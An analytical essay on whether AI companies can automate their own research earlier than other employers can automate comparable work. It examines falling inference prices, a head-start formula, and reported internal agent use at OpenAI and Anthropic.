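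### Other employers with valuable tasks

Any employer with expensive staff and costly delays can have a high ceiling on what it would pay per task. A drug company loses sales each day a medicine is late to market. A trading firm may have only hours to act on an idea before competitors find it, and a law firm working on a large merger can charge enough to cover a lot of inference.

Many outside customers already spend heavily, but their yearly spending doesn't show how much they would pay for a single hard task. Kahawatungu reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. At $4,000 per task, $100,000 would buy only 25 tasks, and a large firm could instead spend it on thousands of cheap ones.

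Outside buyers also look for ways to pay less. The investor Tunguz writes that his inference spending passed an annual rate of $100,000 within two quarters. He then used six months of past tasks to test and tune an open-source model. After a weekend's work, it matched his old set-up at 12% of the cost. This is one man's account of his own tasks, but it shows that buyers outside AI companies can adapt their tools too.

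AI research may therefore be one of several kinds of work automated early. High-paying customers also make internal use more expensive, because an AI company gives up revenue from them when it keeps chips for itself. Early automation could still speed up AI progress, because an AI company's agents might improve the next model, while a drug company's would not.

Employers may not have to pay much to automate some ordinary work. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, which any employer of engineers would pay. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of data-entry keyers, bookkeepers and others whose jobs are most vulnerable to automation. They had used AI for three times as many relevant tasks as people in less exposed jobs, but still for far fewer than they could have. An AI company's willingness to pay more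 per task doesn't determine whether AI takes over an easy office task before a hard research task.

### When automation is possible but doesn't pay

Computer vision is an earlier case in which AI could do more work than was worth automating for employers. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) identified 420 visual tasks in a US government database of occupations, such as inspecting products for damage. They asked people familiar with the jobs how accurate a system would need to be. Then they estimated the cost of building and running one for five years and compared it with the cost of the workers. Visual tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming, and the tasks worth automating for the firms concerned made up only 23% of that pay.

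Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A system that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year in wages. They estimate that engineering a typical system costs $1.765 million up front, plus $243,000 a year for maintenance. Over five years, at their 5% discount rate, the system would cost about $2.9 million and save roughly $65,000.

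They also found that if the system were worth twice as much as the worker, the share of pay worth automating would rise only from 23% to 30%. If every further doubling added another 7 points, an employer that valued the system at 10 times the worker would find about 46% worth automating. Employers willing to pay more would therefore automate some tasks earlier, but many tasks would remain uneconomic to automate.

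For the bakery, most of the expense would be in building a vision system, because each task needs a separate one and only large employers can spread that expense over enough workers. Running the system costs almost nothing, since a chip that rented for 34 cents an hour could process about 50 million images in that time. An AI company, by contrast, has already built a general model but pays each time its agents attempt a task. The vision results therefore support the distinction between possible and profitable automation, but they can't be used to estimate how large the head start in AI research would be.

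The price of a given level of AI performance has also fallen much faster than the 22% a year that Svanberg and colleagues assumed for computing. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that it has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, though that measure reflects better models as well as cheaper chips.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, models employers who can automate part of a task. It finds that about 11% of the pay for visual tasks was worth automating for individual firms. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 23%, because the new model counts savings from partial automation, which made up most of the total. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so an employer often does best to stop improving a system before it can work alone.

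An AI company with a high ceiling on what it will pay per task could afford to go further towards full automation than most employers. But it might stop partway and keep researchers for the parts that agents do badly. Li and colleagues found that far more automation becomes worthwhile when many firms share one system, because each pays only part of the development cost. AI companies sell such shared systems, which helps other employers catch up.

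### A small workforce needs few chips

AI companies also have few people to replace, which could bring early automation even if every employer would pay the same for a task.

Epoch AI roughly estimated how many workers OpenAI's chips could replace in 2025 on tasks that AI could already do. It put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would match that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which would lower the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million.

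The leading AI companies together had about 10,000 employees. One worker's worth of inference for each of them would take 0.14% of OpenAI's capacity, which is enough for 7 million workers. If each agent needed a hundred times as many tokens because it made many attempts at every task, the share would be 14%. Replacing the world's working population, which is hundreds of times larger than 7 million, would take hundreds of times OpenAI's capacity even without the extra attempts.

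The cost looks manageable too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on computing in mid-2025, and 44% of that, or $5.7 billion, went to running models. Replacing its 4,000 employees with models, at a hundred times the normal use of tokens, would take about 6% of the $5.7 billion, or $330 million, compared with the $6 billion of the employees' stock-based pay. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, however, replacing them would take all of the $5.7 billion and leave nothing for customers.

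A company that could run AI researchers cheaply would probably want many more than one for each employee. Running thirty for each of the 10,000 employees would take about 4% of OpenAI's capacity at normal token use, but more than four times its whole capacity if every task needed a hundred times as many tokens. The company would also need chips for experiments.

A small workforce also doesn't put AI research first in line for chips. If chips go to whoever will pay most, their allocation depends on the most each employer would pay per task, and a trading firm with a few hundred analysts needs even fewer chips than an AI company. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says that demand for chips could push their price back up once AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy. An AI company that already has chips wouldn't have to buy more at that price, but it would give up more revenue for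 every chip it kept for itself.

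## How long the head start lasts as prices fall

An employer that would pay ten times as much as others for a task can start using AI for it sooner. This head start lasts more than three years if the price of using AI halves each year, but only one year if the price falls tenfold each year.

### The formula

In the earlier example, an AI company would pay at most $4,000 for an eight-hour task, and a typical employer at most $400. Suppose an agent can do the task today for $40,000, and the price falls tenfold each year. The AI company starts using the agent after one year and the typical employer after two, so the head start is one year.

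In general, let *w* be the most a typical employer would pay for the task, *P* the price premium, *c* today's price for a completed task, and *d* the factor by which that price falls each year. After *t* years the price is c/d^t. The AI company starts when the price reaches P × w, and the typical employer starts when it reaches w:

AI company: t = log(c / (P × w)) / log d

typical employer: t = log(c / w) / log d

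Subtracting the first from the second gives

head start = log P / log d

The length of the head start doesn't depend on today's price. If the task cost $4 million instead of $40,000, both employers would wait two years longer, and the head start would still be one year.

| Price premium | Price falls 5-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |
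| 10 | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 15 | 1.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |

Paying more extends the head start only slightly, because the head start grows with the logarithm of the premium. Raising the premium from 10 to 100 only doubles the head start. If prices fall tenfold a year, a three-year head start requires a premium of 1,000, which means paying $400,000 for something that other employers value at $400. The comparison of researchers' and engineers' pay suggested a premium of 5 to 15, which would give AI companies a head start of about a year if prices fell that fast.

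The formula also holds only if the price starts above what the AI company would pay. If the task first becomes possible at $800, the AI company starts at once, and the typical employer waits only for the price to halve, which takes less than four months if prices fall tenfold a year. If it first becomes possible at $300, both can start immediately, so the premium gives the AI company no head start.

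### Why the price of a token is the wrong price

The *d* in the formula refers to the price of a completed task, but AI companies publish prices per token. The two are related as follows:

price per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success

A new model can therefore make a task cheaper even if its tokens cost more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The price per token nearly tripled over those eight months, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold, or about fivefold a year.

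The cost of an answer can also rise while token prices fall, because a reasoning model may write many more tokens. Studies of AI prices disagree partly because some measure the price per token and others measure the cost of getting a result.

### How fast prices have fallen

An early Epoch AI analysis tracked the price per token of models that could match leading models' scores on six benchmarks. Depending on the score, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI was unsure that they would continue. It has since called this analysis less than ideal evidence, because the analysis doesn't account for the long outputs of reasoning models.

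Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available token price, taken from archived web pages going back to April 2024. They estimated that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. When they included every model, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two.

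Their data are thinnest on software engineering, the subject closest to AI research. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs, they had 21 price points from 19 models. The average fall was similar to that on the other benchmarks, but the margin of error included no fall. The best evidence on prices therefore comes from exam questions, and nobody has a comparable price series for week-long research tasks.

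Epoch AI's 13-fold annual fall comes from *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. They also count the tokens used, and track the cheapest model that can reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, costs fell by 39% to 43% a quarter on the games and 50% to 52% on mathematics. That compounds to about 7- to 9-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

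In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the Oxford economist Louis Zhu asks a different question and gets a much lower figure. He built a price index of the kind that statistical agencies use for computers. He combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability number for each of 782 models, then estimated how list prices per token changed from month to month for models of equal capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, these prices fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. At a rate of 40%, a premium of 10 would last four and a half years.

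| Study | Price it follows | Annual fall | Head start at a premium of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early analysis | Tokens from models that reach a given score | 9- to 900-fold | 0.3 to 1.0 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold | 1.0 to 1.4 years |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13-fold | 0.9 years |
| Zhu | Tokens across the market at equal capability | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years |

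An employer deciding whether to automate a task would look for the cheapest model that can do it and would care about the total bill, so the middle two rows are the best guide to *d*. With a premium of 5 to 15, they give a head start of seven to twenty months.

Zhu's result is still a reason not to treat that range as settled. Even when he followed only the cheapest tokens from capable models, the price fell just 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, depending on how capable the models had to be. His index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. He also tried to measure the price per completed task, but he had token counts from only one date, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to all earlier months. These results are consistent with either a rise or a fall in that price. They cover only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest for their level in Emberson and Roodman's data, too few to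 test the 13-fold figure.

Zhu's estimate also depends on which benchmarks go into the capability number. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if the questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the estimated distances between them. Across his methods, prices fell by between 29% and 59% a year, so a premium of 10 would last between 2.6 and 6.8 years.

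### Prices fall in steps, and fastest at first

Prices have fallen unevenly, so a steady annual rate is a simplification. In Zhu's index, half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The prices of existing models hardly changed. An AI company's head start on a task would therefore tend to end abruptly, when someone releases a cheap model that can do the task, and its length would depend a good deal on when such models are released.

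Costs also fall faster for new capabilities than for old ones. In Emberson and Roodman's data, the cost of a given score falls by an average of 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model first reaches it, and by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

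The head start on a task therefore depends on when its price falls from the AI company's limit to the other employer's. If the price starts just above the AI company's limit, it crosses that range while falling fastest, and a premium of 10 gives a head start of about six months. If the price starts hundreds of times higher, it may take two years to reach the AI company's limit. By then it is falling more slowly, and the same premium gives a head start of about eighteen months. So the tasks that are most expensive at first may have the longest head starts.

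Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to offer a capability can charge extra until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from a shrinking profit margin, and a company with spare chips could have used the model on its own research sooner than the list price implies.

Better chips account for little of the fall in prices. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If chips were the only source of savings, a tenfold premium would last almost six years. Most of the rest comes from software and better training, including distillation, which lets a small model imitate an expensive one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods cut prices about threefold a year. Their figure excludes the effect of hardware and covers only models that anyone can run, where competition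 keeps profit margins low. Slower progress in these methods would lengthen the head start more than any plausible increase in what AI companies are willing to pay.

### Whether high costs last

Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how burdensome inference costs will be. Ord argues that reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Customers then pay for those outputs every time they use the model.

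He also argues that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to improve a model. His main evidence is a pair of charts from OpenAI showing how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on a mathematics competition. A hundred times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. That is roughly half the gain, so matching inference would take two hundredfold increases, or 10,000 times more training. On this view, AI companies will increasingly have to make progress by running models for longer, and paying for the extra inference on every task.

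Epoch AI accepts that new capabilities can be expensive at first but disputes that they stay expensive. It points out that Ord compared only models that were the best available when they came out, and did not look at what the same work cost later. In its example, an AI can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If the price falls tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

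Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's charts had no numbers on the computing axis, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. On similar tests, a later training method had more than twice the slope of an older one, although with far less computing than OpenAI used.

Epoch AI is less sure that prices will keep falling. A model below a certain size may never make a good general agent, however well a company trains it, and small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle. These imitators also do unusually well on benchmarks, which may make prices seem to fall faster than they do for real work.

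Each task may become cheap within a couple of years, as Epoch AI expects, even if the newest tasks are always expensive, as Ord expects. If both are right, an AI company would have a short head start on each task, but there would always be some tasks that only it could afford. In the $50,000 example, an AI company willing to pay 10 times as much as an employer who would pay $5,000 could buy the work immediately, one year before the employer.

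Redwood Research disputes the point on which Ord and Epoch AI agree, that new capabilities arrive at a high price. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, it points out that the cost per task can rise simply because the tasks are bigger. Suppose one model spends $5 on a job that takes an engineer an hour, and its successor spends $100 on a job that takes a week. The model's cost has risen 20-fold, but at $120 an hour the engineer's cost has risen 40-fold, from $120 to $4,800, so the newer model is cheaper relative to the engineer than the old one was.

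Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at the limit of their ability for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. The price would have to rise more than thirtyfold before an ordinary employer had reason to hire a person instead, so the head start for such tasks is zero. The premium would then matter only where an AI company could get the work done earlier by spending heavily on an older model. Redwood's figure covers tasks that are relatively easy to check, but it is the strongest evidence that falling prices may leave AI companies with little head start.

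### An extreme case: o3 and ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 made a breakthrough on it, but its most expensive setting cost thousands of dollars a puzzle. Gundlach and colleagues repeat a reported figure of $3,000. About fourteen months later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% for $0.52 a puzzle, according to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

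At face value, the price fell almost 5,800-fold, or about 1,700-fold a year. At that rate, a premium of 10 would last less than four months. The true fall could be larger, because Gemini also scored higher than o3, and a weaker model might have matched o3 for less.

There are better reasons to think that the comparison exaggerates the fall in price. The $3,000 was an estimate for a model that OpenAI was not yet selling, and it was for o3's highest level of spending, where each further point costs far more than the last. If a buyer had accepted a somewhat lower score for $30 a puzzle, the fall from that price would be 58-fold, or about 32-fold a year, and the head start would double to eight months.

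The price of reaching a given benchmark score can also fall faster than the price of doing the work the benchmark is meant to represent. Once a test is famous, AI companies can train on similar puzzles, and a small model can learn the format without getting much better at anything else. AI research offers fewer such shortcuts, because an experiment someone has already done is rarely worth repeating.

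On a different test, the price fell much more slowly from a similar starting point. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on Emberson and Roodman's study, answering 81% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly cost $0.30 a question with o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. That is 725 times cheaper, or a fall of at least 80-fold a year. This is still much faster than the study's average, so neither case is a good guide to the typical task.

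### Slow adoption

The formula assumes that employers start using AI on the day it becomes worth the price. In practice they have to notice, choose a supplier, connect the model to their systems and reorganise the work. Adding these delays gives

gap = log P / log d + typical employer's delay − AI company's delay

If the typical employer takes two years to make the change and the AI company takes a month, a head start of one year becomes a gap of 2.9 years. If prices fell 50-fold a year instead of tenfold, the gap would still be 2.5 years, so with delays this long, the speed at which prices fall makes little difference to it.

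Falling prices may encourage employers to wait. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why a customer would adopt a service now if a better and cheaper one is only weeks or months away. An AI company racing its rivals has less reason to wait. Customers who do adopt AI don't constantly switch to the cheapest model, as Pplware notes. Many therefore pay more than the prices used in the studies of the cheapest model. But an employer who expects the price to fall can prepare and start as soon as it does.

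If AI companies automate their work years before other employers do, that won't by itself show that they got there by paying more, because slow adoption elsewhere can also produce a gap.

A chip shortage could also widen the gap. Epoch AI thinks one may be near, and expects it to raise the price of the best models while everyday users move to smaller ones. If prices fell more slowly, the head start on the newest tasks would last longer, but internal use would also cost more in lost sales. The effect on any one task may be brief, because Epoch AI expects efficiency gains to let small models quickly catch up with today's best.

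### A moving frontier

The formula describes one task at a time, but models keep learning to do new ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose over the period they studied, even though the cost of reaching any given score fell fast. Users kept moving to larger models that reason for longer. If AI research follows the same pattern, an AI company would automate each year's expensive tasks while other employers automated the previous year's, and it could stay about a year ahead indefinitely.

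A one-year head start can mean a large difference in what agents can do. Redwood found that the length of task models can do cheaply was doubling every three months. If that continues, that length will grow 16-fold in a year. If price were all that held other employers back, then by the time they could profitably give agents a day's work, an AI company with a one-year head start could give them about three weeks' work. If prices fell faster, the head start would last fewer months, but task lengths might also be growing faster, so the difference in what agents could do wouldn't necessarily shrink. The difference would shrink if the longer tasks were impossible at any price, because the AI company would then have to wait for a better model like everyone else.

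## What companies report about their own use

If AI companies have a head start of about a year, they should already be giving agents research work that other employers leave to people. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on their own use of AI. Both clearly use agents heavily, but it is harder to tell whether they are paying for work that would be too expensive for anyone else.

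### OpenAI's spending per researcher

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and its 90th-percentile researcher more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. The average OpenAI employee received $1.5 million in stock in 2025, so the median researcher's agents cost about a tenth of that amount, and the 90th-percentile researcher's agents cost more than the full amount.

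"Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. A tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and another 40% use at least $600, so the average is at least $940, well above the median. If spending follows a lognormal distribution, a common pattern when a few values are very large, the average is about $3,800 and the top tenth of researchers account for about three-quarters of the total.

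The median was $14 a day in late March, according to Tunguz, so it rose more than 40-fold in under five months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median reached about $150 by June, stayed near that level into July, and then climbed steeply to about $600. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, guesses that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, most of the increase came from a better model that outsiders could not yet buy, and OpenAI may not have become more willing to pay for a given task. If Astra's tokens also cost more, part of the increase was a higher price for the same amount of work.

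Daily spending also doesn't show how much is spent per task, which is what the price premium concerns. A researcher who uses $7,000 a day might spend it all on one hard problem or on seventy jobs at $100 each. Many software firms would pay $100 for a job that takes an engineer a day, but they would need a special reason to pay $7,000 for it.

### What internal use costs

API prices include a profit margin, which can be roughly estimated from Anthropic's prospectus. The company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its spending on serving customers was therefore about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, well below the 24 cents estimated from OpenAI's split of computing.

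Anthropic also says that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had. If so, using a dollar's worth of Claude internally means losing a dollar's sale. Anthropic would have spent about 19 cents of that dollar on partner fees and marketing, so it loses about 81 cents. The table applies both rates to OpenAI's researchers, although OpenAI's margins may differ.

| Researcher | Yearly use at API prices | Cost if the chips would be idle (15%) | Cost if customers would buy the computing (81%) |
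|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $150,000 | $22,500 | $121,500 |
| 90th percentile | $1.75 million | $262,500 | $1.42 million |

For a company that is short of chips, the API price is therefore a fairly good guide to what internal use costs. Anthropic was short of chips, yet Tom's Hardware estimates that it put at least $5.9 billion, or two-thirds of its computing, into training, research and internal use. It evidently valued that work more than the extra sales. But the $5.9 billion includes training runs and experiments, so it can't be used to work out how much Anthropic gave up to run agents.

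According to an amended version of the prospectus, published by early November, the monthly value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude at customer prices passed its monthly spending on staff, not counting stock, in April 2026 (Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). At a computing cost of 15 cents per dollar of customer price, the computing for that use cost about 15% of that payroll. Internal use kept growing, and by September its value was more than 250 times what it had been in January.

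Growth of 250-fold in eight months means doubling every month, on average. At a steady rate, internal use in September would have been worth about 32 times as much as in April, but the actual growth may have been as uneven as OpenAI's. The total covers sales and operations staff as well as researchers. Some of Anthropic's staff use models that the company has not released. These have no customer price, so Anthropic had to choose one.

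### Running time and finished work

OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 of them come to 24.8 hours, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. That is about one agent per researcher running day and night. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. By June, according to OpenAI, the top 1% of its daily users of Codex, its coding agent, were running more than 60 agent-hours a day, which takes at least three agents at once.

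*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 figure as more than three days of research output for each day that a person works. This is a misreading, because an agent can run all night on an approach that fails, or several agents can write versions of the same code and the researcher keeps one. This reading can also understate output, because agents often work faster than people. METR estimated that a model could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In a passage that Ftrain quotes, Anthropic compares this estimate with its own finding that 99.9% of turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, end within about 42 minutes. METR's number measures how difficult a task is for a person, while Anthropic's measures how long the model runs before it stops. An hour of running time might therefore replace several hours of human work or none.

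Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and to label whether the agent had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. However, these rates exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't establish. A bug fix is easy to score, but a judgement about which of two research ideas is more promising may not have a known outcome for months. The success rates therefore probably describe the easier parts of research better than the harder parts.

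Over the previous six months, people also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Like checking, these interventions add to the cost of completed tasks. At OpenAI's average stock-based pay of $750 an hour, a 15-minute intervention by a researcher would cost almost $190, which is more than the model would cost on a task that uses $100 of inference.

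### Which research tasks OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by task, using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks. In January, agents used most of their tokens on code for research and infrastructure. By August, they were writing more tokens in every category, with especially fast growth in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share. Tokens are a poor measure of planning, because a decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence, while a bug fix may take thousands of lines. But the small share is consistent with OpenAI's account that people still set its research priorities.

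The best evidence that agents have replaced some human work comes from OpenAI's support teams. Several of them held office hours where researchers could bring experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI found no sign that they had moved to another channel staffed by people. More researchers chose to ask an agent instead of a colleague, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on an AI classifier's judgement or on token prices.

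The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Agents may have contributed, but OpenAI's computing capacity grew a lot over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index, on 17 September 2026. It uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, which runs from no use of AI through assistance and collaboration to full autonomy. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was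 fully autonomous.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and separate Claude models assigned the levels.

Steady progress in what AI can do could produce a jump from 1% to 26% in six months, because the index counts a task only once AI's role in it passes a threshold. Suppose AI does 70% of the steps in every task in February and 90% in August, and a task counts as led by AI once AI does 80% of the steps. The index would rise from zero to 100%, although AI's share of the steps had risen by only 20 points. Much of Anthropic's work was already at the level of collaboration, so many tasks may have been just below the threshold.

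The choice of tasks could also affect the result. When agents make a task easy, such as checking on a training run every ten minutes, staff ask for it more often. A sample of July's tasks would contain many of these requests. If Anthropic weighted tasks by how often they occurred, the index would rise even if people kept doing all the work they did before.

Anthropic's own models did the rating, which is an obvious weakness, though perhaps not the most serious one. The raters had to decide who did the work. This is often easier than judging its quality because an agent's actions are logged, but human thinking leaves fewer records. A researcher may spend a week working out what to test and then type two lines of instructions, and a rater who sees only the records would credit the agent with most of the work. People could measure this error by interviewing those who did a random sample of the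 same tasks and then rating the tasks themselves.

None of this involves price. Claude could lead 26% of Anthropic's research work entirely through tasks that any software firm would pay for.

### Code written by AI

Anthropic's figures for code are higher. Claude was writing 80% of the company's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In September, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code. From July through September, engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as the 2024 average. In June, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping 8 times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. The two multiples use different baselines, so they can't be used to calculate growth over the summer.

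The September figures are hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote 90% of the code and total output per engineer was 45 times the 2024 average, people wrote 4.5 times as much per engineer as they did in 2024. Yet Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for people to be writing no more than they did in 2024. Either the true share is far above 90%, or the two figures count different things. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, a change or a set of changes. Anthropic also acknowledges that no outside party has verified several of its operating metrics, and it has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code.

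Engineers can't be reviewing all this code as they used to, since someone who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed. The Next Web reports that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June, and Claude now does some of the reviewing. Much of the new code may also be disposable, such as a script that someone runs once to plot a result. AI's share of the code can therefore approach 100% while people still do most of the work that determines whether a new model is good.

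### An outside assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR's researchers interviewed staff and saw internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

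Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had estimated about six times. These estimates come from interviews and informal Slack polls, and they are far larger than any measured change in the pace of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before.

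An earlier METR survey suggests one reason for the difference. In May, METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR thinks people tend to answer such questions in terms of speed, which overstates value. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week. The project gains little if the researcher would never have spent a week on it. Anthropic's staff may be counting many tasks like this.

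METR also found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so some Anthropic staff were using models that customers couldn't buy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He summarized METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

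### Use outside AI companies

Programmers elsewhere have also taken up agents quickly. The share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that showed signs of a coding agent more than doubled after late 2025, and users of Claude Code spent an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. The Next Web puts Claude Code's share of all public commits on GitHub at 4.5%, or 2.6 million a week. (A commit is a saved set of changes.)

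Comparing that 4.5% with the 90% inside Anthropic makes outside use look too low, because the 4.5% counts only one company's agent and covers public GitHub projects, which include students' exercises and hobbies, but not the private code that businesses write. The 20-hour average instead makes use look too high, because it covers only people who already use the tool, while OpenAI's figures cover its whole research organisation.

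Anthropic's sales are a better comparison, because the company values its internal use at the prices it charges customers. Its revenue rose about 3.5-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026, while its internal use rose more than 250-fold between January and September. Even allowing for the slightly different periods and a low starting point, staff increased their use of Claude much faster than customers did.

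Some customers were holding back because of price. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that businesses faced growing bills as more employees tried AI, and found that most tasks didn't need the most advanced model. For some tasks they turned to cheap Chinese models that anyone can download and run. We would expect this if employers had a lower limit on what they would pay per task.

Limited supply held others back. Demand for Claude Code was so strong in the spring that it had frequent outages, so customers would have used more at the same price if Anthropic had had the chips. Dataconomy reports that Anthropic's 2025 research on its business customers found that they were not very sensitive to price and cared more about whether the model could do the task. The main obstacle to harder uses was getting the right data to the model. Businesses may have become more careful since then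 because their bills have grown. But cheaper tokens alone won't lead a company to automate its legal analysis if its records are scattered over a dozen old systems.

### Whether expensive inference explains the difference

Some evidence suggests that AI companies are buying work at rates that ordinary employers would find poor. If AI does work for about 3% of what a person would cost, as Redwood Research estimates, the median OpenAI researcher's $600 a day of AI use would replace $20,000 of human work, or 167 hours of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. That would be about 21 extra eight-hour days of work every day. Even the Anthropic staff who used the best internal model reported an average gain of only about 12 times, and the median answers in METR's May survey were no higher than 2 times.

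The companies must therefore be getting much less for their money than Redwood's figure implies. They may be using agents on research problems where success is rare and expensive, as we would expect if the argument for early automation is right. They may also be wasting a lot of money. An employee who never sees a bill has little reason to stop an agent that is making no progress, and may start four agents on a job that needs one.

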